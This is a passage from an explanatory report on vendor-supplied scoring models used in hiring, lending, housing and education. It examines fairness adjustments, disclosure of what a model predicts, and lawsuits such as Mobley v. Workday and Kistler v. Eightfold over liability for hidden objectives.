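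These results come from one college and a simulated contract. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their copy's predictions match the real product's, and they had no figures for how many students it flags. They expect the general patterns to recur elsewhere, but not the exact rates. They also adapted the methods, so the original versions might behave differently.

### More encouraging results

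In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) found that separate cut-offs can work well. They trained 11,000 models with a range of ordinary and fairness-enhancing methods, mostly on US census survey data. In each of 11 scenarios, they took the model with the best underlying accuracy and gave each racial group its own cut-off to bring the error rates closer together. For any given remaining gap in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as those produced by any other method they tested, including methods that need full control over training.

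This suggests that a buyer may not be at a great disadvantage if it can't take part in training. But Cruz and Hardt could pick the best of 1,000 models, while a buyer has only the one it bought. They also measured errors against the recorded outcomes, so their results don't show whether those outcomes were the right ones to predict.

Whether adjusting outputs helps also seems to depend on the size of the original gap between groups. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group-specific cut-offs to models in areas such as lending, healthcare and education, and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. The cut-offs narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5.

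Four of the five failures among the large gaps were due to tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. These failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on records the model had not been trained on, which a buyer can do with its own data.

Narla also found a case much like the college that flags half its students. A loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Adjustment made the rates nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level. Before the adjustment, it had predicted default for less than 4%, and the true rate was 20%. Part of the increase came from a change in how the software weighted errors,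 and Narla did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the fairness adjustment.

A buyer should also check groups it was not trying to help. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods and found that correcting for one characteristic can widen the gap for another. A hospital that equalises errors between men and women could make errors less equal between younger and older patients.

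### Changing the inputs instead

Wang and colleagues propose altering the data the purchased model receives about the disadvantaged group, while leaving the model and its cut-off unchanged. The buyer first collects records from its own population, including outcomes and group membership. A program then gradually gives more weight to some of the disadvantaged group's records and less to others, until the model's results for the two groups are as close as it can get them. The weighted records represent a hypothetical mix of people, and the program works out the smallest changes that would turn the real group into that mix. It then makes such changes, partly at random, to each new record from the disadvantaged group before the model scores it.

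Wang and colleagues tested this on two public data sets. In one, a model predicted a low income for 87% of women and 70% of men. After the repair, it did so for 69% of women. However, the model became much worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones, and its AUROC among women fell from 0.895 to 0.758. The method did better when the aim was to equalize how often the model missed high-earning women and men. The gap between those rates fell from 16 percentage points to less than one, while the AUROC among women dropped only to 0.880.

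The repair works by giving the model false information. In the income data, 18% of the women were married, compared with 39% in the mix that equalised predictions. A buyer can stop the program from changing particular facts, but this may leave more of the gap in place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is awkward in lending, because a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer. They designed the method for buyers whose population differs from the vendor's, but in their experiments they trained and repaired each model on data from the same population.

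A later proposal is much simpler. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, submit each record twice, once for each value of the protected characteristic, and average the scores:

adjusted score = ½ × [score as a man + score as a woman]

In nine tests on public data, averaging the two scores cut the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. But this works only if the model takes the characteristic as an input. If the vendor has deleted sex from the data, the two scores are identical and averaging them changes nothing, even if career breaks and part-time work still reveal who is a woman. The contract must also allow the buyer to submit altered records, which McConvey and colleagues assumed their college could not do.

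### Faults that no adjustment can detect

A buyer with reliable outcome records can correct a cut-off that suited another organisation, or scores that run too high for its own population. Where the law allows, it can also narrow a gap in error rates between two large groups. These corrections all treat the recorded outcome as the truth.

At the Ontario college, students who transferred elsewhere counted as unsuccessful, along with those who ran out of money or failed the course. A method could equalise errors across groups without anyone noticing that some of these "struggling" students had never needed an adviser. Methods that compare only selection rates don't use the outcome, so they can't show that it is the wrong one to use either.

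Adjusting a model's outputs can sometimes correct for a bad target once somebody has found the problem. In the earlier example, a hospital predicts costs, and patients in group B cost less than equally needy patients in group A. Cut-offs of 4,000 for group A and 3,200 for group B would admit both groups at the same level of need. But to calculate the 3,200 cut-off, the hospital would need a separate measure of how ill its patients were.

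Even that would not help if the target ranks individuals in the wrong order. At the hotel group, any cut-off low enough to get Ines an interview also qualifies Tom, who scores higher but would be worse at the job. If there is room for only one of them, Tom gets the interview.

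## What are the people who are scored told?

The hotel group's tool scored Ines at 0.35, and she gets an email thanking her for her interest. The recruiter does not tell her that a tool scored her or that it was estimating how long she would stay.

Real applicants may learn just as little. Erin Kistler, a product manager with about 19 years' experience, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), she alleges that Eightfold scored her for PayPal and that nobody told her or showed her the result. The application form's web address contained "eightfold.ai/careers", but few applicants would recognise that as a clue.

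Some employers have to reveal a little more. New York City's Local Law 144 also requires them to tell applicants that they use a screening tool and which characteristics it assesses, but Wright and colleagues' students found such notices from only 13 of 391 employers. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants if they use AI in hiring decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). In May, state officials proposed that the notice also cover the product, its developer, its purpose and the kinds of data collected, but they withdrew the proposal in June. Even under the proposal, an employer could have given the purpose as "finding the best candidates" and left out the outcome the tool predicts.

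### The reasons a lender must give

American lenders have to explain more than employers do. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must either give the specific main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be the factors that actually lowered the score, even if their connection with creditworthiness is not obvious. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a minimum score is not specific enough.

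The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to leave out how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed:

shortfall on a factor = average points of people who just passed − applicant's points

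The lender then lists the factors with the largest shortfalls, usually no more than four.

Suppose two banks buy credit-card models from different vendors. The first bank's model predicts whether a customer will fall three months behind on payments, and the second bank's predicts how much the customer will pay in interest and fees. Dana owes $9,000 on her cards and pays interest every month, while Maya pays her cards off in full. The first bank refuses Dana, who falls short by 30 points on card balances and 15 on length of credit history. The second refuses Maya, who falls short by 40 and 15 points on the same two factors.

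Both women receive a letter with the reasons "balances on existing cards" and "length of credit history". Dana's balances are too high and Maya's are too low, but neither bank has to say so. If Dana pays off her debt, her chances will improve at the first bank and worsen at the second. Each bank could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence that named its target.

A lender can give lawful reasons for refusing someone without knowing the vendor's formula, provided the vendor supplies accurate reasons with each score. Vendors of credit scores commonly do this with standard codes. If nobody can supply the reasons, the lender cannot lawfully use the score to refuse people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, took this position in 2022, when it warned lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate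 reasons. But a vendor can supply accurate reasons without telling the lender which outcome the model predicts.

### When a score counts as a consumer report

People's rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 depend on whether the decision relied on a "consumer report". Kistler and Bhaumik explain that the term includes information about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, as well as their credit, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. Reports on prospective tenants also count. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, usually for a fee.

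Employers have the most duties. Before obtaining a report, they must give the applicant a separate notice and get permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, they must provide a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights. They must then wait a reasonable time and, if they still decide to reject the applicant, send another notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. The table shows the main duties under the two federal laws.

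| Decision | Who must give notice | What the person receives | Can the deployer comply without understanding the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of credit | Lender | The main reasons, or an offer to supply them | Only if someone supplies accurate reasons |
| Refusal of credit or a tenancy because of a consumer report | Lender or landlord | The agency's name, the right to a free copy and to dispute errors, and any credit score used | Yes |
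| Rejection for a job because of a consumer report | Employer | A request for permission, a copy of the report before the rejection, and a notice after it | Yes |
| Rejection for a job because of any other score | Nobody | Nothing | There is no duty to meet |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require a landlord or employer to give reasons for turning someone down. The notice they send must say that the agency that supplied the report did not make the decision and cannot explain it. A landlord who doesn't understand a tenant score can therefore refer the applicant to a vendor that can't explain the refusal either, and neither breaks the law.

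### The Houston teachers

In 2011, the Houston school district licensed EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS Institute, Courthouse News reported. The system estimated how much each teacher's students had improved on standardised tests compared with other students in Texas. The district used the scores in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014.

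The teachers knew broadly what EVAAS measured but could not check its calculations. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS treated the formula and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone to do so. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access to the code than a teacher would have had.

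Correcting a known mistake was also difficult. Because the scores depended on comparisons, changing one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores, and the district would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis.

The judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions, because the constitutional standard of rationality is very lenient. But he let them go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process, the right to a fair procedure before a public body takes away something such as a job. He did not find that any particular score was wrong. He also saw no need to force SAS to reveal its secrets, because the district could stop dismissing teachers based on scores they could not challenge.

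The two sides settled in October 2017, before a trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them. It also paid $237,000 toward the union's legal fees and had stopped using EVAAS, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). Employees of private companies cannot make the same argument, because the constitutional right to due process applies only against public bodies.

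### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of a tenant's rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening vendor, gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her application. Its report did not explain how it had calculated the score or what the score meant. The management company turned her down because of the report. When she sent references showing years of prompt rent payments, the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

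Louis and another applicant sued in federal court in 2022. They alleged that SafeRent relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the value of vouchers. They also alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

A voucher reduces what a landlord loses when a tenant misses payments. For example, if a voucher covers $1,300 of an $1,800 monthly rent and the tenant misses one in ten payments of the remaining $500, the landlord loses an average of $50 a month. Without the voucher, the average loss would be $180. A score based only on credit history would be the same in both cases. A list of influential factors would not have exposed this problem, because it covers only the facts the model uses.

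In July 2023, the judge allowed the main discrimination claims to proceed. SafeRent had argued that housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the final decisions, but the judge rejected that argument. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the score discriminated.

SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company agreed to pay about $2.3 million. For five years, it also can't give landlords a score or a recommendation for applicants using vouchers, unless an outside organisation acceptable to both sides has validated a new score. Landlords can still see these applicants' records, but they have to judge the records themselves. The settlement does not require SafeRent to tell other applicants what their scores predict.

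### Kistler v. Eightfold

Kistler and her fellow plaintiff, Sruti Bhaumik, allege that Eightfold combines an application with information from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then rates the applicant's "likelihood of success". They argue that these scores are consumer reports, so Eightfold and its customers should have followed the rules on notice, permission and copies. They do not need to prove that the scores are biased.

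Their complaint also gives some evidence of what the "degree of match" stands for. They quote marketing material in which Eightfold lists interviews, offers and hires as examples of the "real outcomes" in its training data. These outcomes are employers' decisions and don't show how well anyone did the job. According to the complaint, an Eightfold engineer also described a factor called "hireability", the likelihood that the person would join a company like the one hiring. An applicant could therefore get a low score because employers had passed over similar people, or because the model expected her to turn down an offer. But these examples come from marketing and a blog post, and Eightfold may train its models on other outcomes too.

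Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide. In July 2026, it argued that it is a software company and does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

In 2024, the CFPB issued guidance that read the Act broadly. It suggested that a vendor could be a consumer reporting agency if it produced scores using data from other employers or public sources. The hotel group's vendor might have qualified on that reading, because it trained its tool on its earlier clients' records. The CFPB rescinded the guidance in 2025, but as Epstein Becker Green point out, this did not change the Act, which the court will have to interpret.

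No court had decided the question as of September 2026, when Epstein Becker Green published the latest account of the case. Eightfold had moved the case from a California state court to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August but had not yet ruled. If she lets the case continue, she will have decided only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

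Kistler told the New York Times, in remarks quoted by the National Law Review, that she can't address any problems with her applications because she gets no feedback. If she wins, she could see a copy of a report before an employer rejected her because of it, and correct errors such as a wrong job title. But the Act's dispute procedure is for inaccurate or incomplete information, so it would be of little use against a score that correctly predicted the wrong outcome. The Act also exempts risk scores and other predictors from an agency's general duty to show people their files, although the copy an employer must provide would presumably include the score.

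### Would disclosure let people cheat?

Vendors and deployers argue that if they revealed more, applicants would "game" the model and competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* describes how four large insurers kept their scoring models from a consumer group by arguing that the models were trade secrets. The insurers also persuaded the authorities that confidentiality was in the public interest.

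Gaming means changing a model's inputs without changing the quality it is supposed to measure. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this does harm only when the model relies on facts loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about, people can alter those facts, and the alterations lead to worse decisions. A borrower who learns that high debt lowers her score and pays it off has become a better risk, so the lender loses nothing. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gaming is a poor argument against all disclosure, though it can justify keeping particular details secret.

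How much an applicant or a competitor could gain depends on what the vendor reveals. The table applies this to the hotel group's tool.

| What the vendor reveals | How an applicant could exploit it | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| The target, staying for twelve months | Promise to stay | Very little |
| The features, such as gaps between jobs | Hide or reword those facts | Ideas for its own model |
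| The weight of each feature and the cut-off | Work out which changes are enough to pass | Much of the design |
| The complete model | Try out many versions of an application | A working copy |

A promise to stay could be a problem if the tool scores cover letters, because applicants can write one without meaning it. The vendor could exclude such promises from the score, and many applicants would guess that employers like to see them even without being told the target. An applicant who learns the target can't change where she worked five years ago, though she could lie about it, as applicants already can.

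The FICO score, which most large American lenders use, is a good test of the argument. FICO publicly states that the score predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. It also publishes the approximate weight of each broad category, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, but keeps the formula secret. Some people gamed the score by paying strangers to add them as authorised users of well-managed credit cards, and FICO changed later versions to limit the benefit. Hiding the target would not have stopped them, because they exploited the way FICO treated a particular feature. However, credit scores are harder to fake than job applications because lenders supply most of the data.

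Secrecy is easier to justify when people are trying to evade detection. The US tax authority does not show people the scores it uses to choose returns for audit. A detailed explanation could help someone hide income, but people already know that the authority is looking for unpaid tax.

Deployers may also worry that explaining decisions to thousands of applicants would take too much work, or would give rejected people material for a lawsuit. Writing individual reasons does take work, but the target is the same for everyone, so the hotel group could state it in the job advertisement. The legal risk is real, since an applicant who knows the target can ask the group to justify it. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle vendors' responsibilities, rather than courts stretching decades-old consumer-reporting laws.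 That view is reasonable, but a vendor can disclose its target before legislators or courts act.

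## Who must disclose the objective, and who is liable for its effects?

The hotel group's vendor could state in one sentence which outcome its model predicts, but few laws come close to requiring this. Legislators have mostly asked vendors to describe a model's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how well it performs, which a vendor can do without disclosing that outcome.

### Two documents under the EU AI Act

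The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. Annex IV of the Act requires the vendor's technical file for such a system to include the main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The hotel vendor would have to explain in the file that its tool predicts who will stay for twelve months. Regulators can demand the file, but the Act gives the hotel group no right to read it.

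The buyer gets a different document, the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The system must also be transparent enough for the buyer to interpret its output. Arguably, a buyer can't interpret a score of 0.35 without knowing which outcome it is the probability of. But Article 13 doesn't repeat the phrase about optimisation, and a vendor could reply that it is enough to describe the score as "suitability for front-desk work". A buyer might do better to ask which recorded outcome the vendor used to calculate the accuracy figure.

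Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer can explain only what it knows, so Ines might be told truthfully that she had a low suitability score without learning of any hidden objective behind it.

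The duties in Articles 13 and 26 and the technical file requirement were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

### What vendors must tell buyers in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and replaced it two years later. The earlier law would have required employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems (HR Dive, 2026). The replacement drops this general duty and relies mainly on disclosure. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

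Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, as enacted, covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The table lists what a vendor must give each buyer and how the hotel vendor could answer.

| What the vendor must supply | What the hotel vendor could write |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | Ranks applicants for front-desk jobs; do not use for dismissals |
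| Categories of training data, as far as known | Application forms and employment records |
| Known limitations and risks | Less reliable for applicants with unusual work histories |
| Instructions for use, monitoring and human review | A recruiter should review applicants near the cut-off |
| Information the buyer needs for its notices to applicants | Product name, version, and types and sources of personal data |

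No item on the list requires the vendor to disclose the target. "Known limitations" comes closest, because a vendor that knows staying for a year is a poor indicator of good work arguably has to disclose that. But many hidden objectives arise without anyone at the vendor noticing such a gap, which leaves no known limitation to report.

The provisions on human review also do not require disclosure of the objective. A reviewer must have enough information to understand a score's intended use, limitations, input categories and principal factors. A reviewer could therefore know that a career gap lowered an applicant's score without knowing that the model treats gaps as a sign that someone will leave.

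Vendors can withhold trade secrets, but a vendor that withholds information the buyer needs for its notices must tell the buyer that it is doing so. This helps the buyer a little, because it can tell a refusal from an oversight. Vendors must also announce updates that are likely to affect a system's results, including changes to default settings. The hotel vendor would probably have to announce a change in its suggested cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5, although it never had to explain why it chose 0.7.

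Two gaps in the law affect products discussed earlier. A company has no duties under the law if its component is used in a decision tool without its actual knowledge, so the maker of a general-purpose language model may have no duties to the hotel vendor. Most of the disclosure duties also don't apply to hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, or to vendors' services for those hospitals, except in employment decisions. A Colorado hospital that bought a tool like Impact Pro therefore could not use the law to demand even the items in the table.

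### What applicants will learn, and the fight over the details

Colorado employers will have to notify applicants before using a tool like the hotel group's. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to request its name, its vendor and the types and sources of personal data it used. Applicants will have the right to correct factual errors, but not predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

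The state's attorney general must settle the details by the time the duties begin, and published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business federation. The draft would require deployers to identify each source of personal data by name, and would presume that they know which sources their vendors used. The Chamber calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and asks to identify categories of sources instead. The hotel group can't name sources its vendor never revealed, but the presumption would give it a good reason to ask before signing a contract.

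The draft would also let people obtain their actual scores. The Chamber fears this would help competitors and fraudsters work out how a model operates. But a single applicant's score reveals very little about the formula, and the law already excludes technology used for fraud prevention. An applicant like Ines could learn that she had scored 0.35, but the draft provisions the Chamber describes would not tell her what the tool predicted she had a 35% chance of doing.

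A third dispute is about when a score counts as having influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision was consistent with it. The Chamber objects that a recruiter may have reached the same conclusion independently. That will sometimes be true, but the employer has the evidence of how the recruiter decided, and the draft lets it use that evidence to rebut the presumption.

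The Chamber also wants at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, so a vendor that has never thought about its target would be a low priority.

### Dividing the blame

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties in Colorado's law, so individuals cannot sue over missing disclosures. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the new law requires courts to divide fault between vendor and deployer according to how much each contributed.

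Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the hotel vendor 70% at fault and the hotel group 30%. The vendor's share would be $70,000 and the hotel group's $30,000. A contract could not shift the vendor's share to the hotel group, because the law voids clauses that make one party cover the other's part in the discrimination. Either company can still buy insurance.

The vendor is liable only if the buyer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. If the hotel group used the scores to choose whom to dismiss, against the vendor's instructions, the vendor could escape liability. This gives vendors a reason to describe their products more narrowly, which could help buyers. A vendor might promise "the best front-desk staff" in its brochure and describe the tool more narrowly in the manual, but the brochure still counts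 as marketing.

### California's broader duty

Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency also begin to apply to automated decisions on 1 January 2027. They cover businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, which excludes many small ones. A business that uses automated technology to make a significant decision must tell people in advance its specific purpose for using the technology and, on request, explain the logic behind the result. As in Colorado, the business can leave trade secrets out of the explanation.

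California requires vendors to tell buyers more than Colorado does. A business that supplies decision technology must give the buyer all the facts it has that the buyer needs for its own risk assessment, which must cover the technology's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. The hotel group could hardly assess its tool's assumptions without knowing that the vendor had used staying for a year as a measure of good work. A vendor could dispute this reading because the rules don't mention a target, but a buyer has a stronger case for being told the target in California than under Colorado's list.

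### Hospitals and banks

Federal rules for hospital software have also come fairly close to requiring disclosure of the target. From January 2025, suppliers of certified records software had to give users information about the predictive tools in it, including the value each tool produces, its intended use, its training data and its test results. Suppliers could still leave out the label, so Epic could have described the output of its first sepsis model as a risk of sepsis without explaining that it had used hospital bills to identify sepsis. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they are still in force before relying on them.

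Bank supervisors have directed their guidance at the buyer of a model rather than the vendor. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to obtain evidence of a purchased model's design, intended use and testing, and to compare its predictions with their own outcomes. If a vendor kept the workings secret, the bank was to rely more on other tests, such as changing the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. The guidance does not bind vendors, but a vendor that wants banks as customers has a commercial reason to answer their questions. A buyer such as a hotel group has no equivalent supervisor telling it to ask them.

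### Can applicants sue the vendor?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

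Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but allowed much of his second to proceed that July. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers. A vendor can be an agent if its customers delegate a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent merely because an employer used its program to filter out everyone over 40, since the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

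At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that deliberately hides a tool's objective from employers, knowing the tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, it seemed nobody would be. Lin concluded that the laws cover agents to close this kind of gap.

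The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. A vendor can know about an unequal effect without intending it, and a vendor that never examined its model's target is even less likely to have intended one. Mobley's case therefore proceeded on disparate impact. People harmed by an objective that nobody noticed will usually have to claim disparate impact too.

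### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't, according to HR Dive. Bussing argues in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the March order changed little, since applicants had been bringing such claims for years. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused because an appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court that covers California may therefore not consider the question for some time.

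Lin also let claims under California law go ahead on 22 June. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she held that a vendor acting as an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable. She found the claims sufficiently connected to California because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A vendor based in California could therefore face claims under the state's law from applicants who live elsewhere.

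The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. More than 15,000 people had already joined a group age claim that Lin provisionally approved in May 2025. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined.

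Workday has a point about configuration, since the same model can have very different effects at different cut-offs. Its point about missing evidence is harder to assess, because applicants rarely know whether a tool scored them. Workday also argues that plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most applicants would expect mainly rejections from both kinds of employer. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday's software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, which would mean that about 92% of applications led to no offer. A useful comparison would need each group's selection rate with and without the features. Workday says the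 plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided any of the disputed facts, including whether the tools discriminated and whether Workday acted as its customers' agent.

The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday denies. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for a job, according to a May 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Like Eightfold's "degree of match", these labels don't show which recorded outcome, if any, the feature was trained on.

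### Bias tests that lawyers can keep secret

The plaintiffs asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that she treated the material as protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for providing legal advice and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday had not given up the privilege by mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit.

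Lin upheld the decision on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. The law firm says Workday's claim covered its lawyers' choices about what to test and how, not the raw data about applicants. Workday could also lose the protection if it used favourable results to defend its tools in court.

The plaintiffs could not get the raw data from Workday for another reason. Workday's contract gives each customer ownership of its own content (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so Beeler found that Workday lacked the legal control over applicants' records that would require it to produce them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports it had prepared for federal employment regulators, which are relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

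Both law firms advise companies to have lawyers direct any bias tests they want to keep confidential. This has some merit, because a vendor that expects every bad result to become evidence against it may decide not to test at all. But it also lets a vendor truthfully tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results to itself. Houston Harbaugh recommends separating tests done for legal advice from those done for regulatory compliance. A buyer shown only the compliance tests would not know whether the other tests had produced different results.

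The ruling probably does not protect the target, because privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A court could presumably still require an engineer to testify about which outcome a model learned to predict. But an applicant would need a pending lawsuit and a lawyer who requested the testimony.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025 directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted. In September 2025 the agency told staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and it has since voted to stop collecting the workforce reports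 described earlier.

In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its bank examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in lending. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against unequal effects in programmes that receive its funding, and its lawyers later argued against the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule.

An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law, so rejected applicants can still sue over race or sex. They can also sue over age, at least in courts that agree with Lin. States can enforce their own laws too. Under California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, an employer's bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim.

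But private lawsuits work less well than agency enforcement when the objective is hidden. The EEOC can investigate a complaint and demand records before anyone goes to court. An applicant has to suspect that a tool scored her, find a lawyer and survive a motion to dismiss before she can demand any records. She may then discover, as the Workday plaintiffs did, that the vendor's tests are privileged and its customers own the data.

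### What a contract can add

Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask for more than the law requires. The table compares terms the hotel group could request.

| Term | What the hotel group would gain | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the target, error weights and suggested cut-off | A clear account of most of the objective | The group still has to judge whether the target suits its purpose |
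| Right to audit | Its own expert could inspect the training code or run tests | The vendor can't open up a language model that belongs to another company |
| Warranty (a binding promise) about accuracy | Compensation if the 78% was false | The figure could be true and the target still wrong |
| Warranty of compliance with discrimination law | A claim against the vendor if the tool breaks the law | The vendor may blame the group's own cut-off |
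| Indemnity (a promise to cover losses) | Help with legal costs and damages | Applicants get no better decisions, and Colorado voids some of these clauses |
| Right to keep scores and outcome records | The means to test the tool later | Records alone don't reveal the target |

The wording of a warranty can determine whether a buyer can object when the vendor changes a model's objective. Suppose the vendor promises that the tool will work "as described in the documentation", and the documentation mentions only "suitability". The vendor could switch the tool's target from staying for a year to passing a first appraisal without breaking that promise. If the vendor promised that the score estimates the chance of staying for a year, the hotel group could check the promise against its own records and object to a change.

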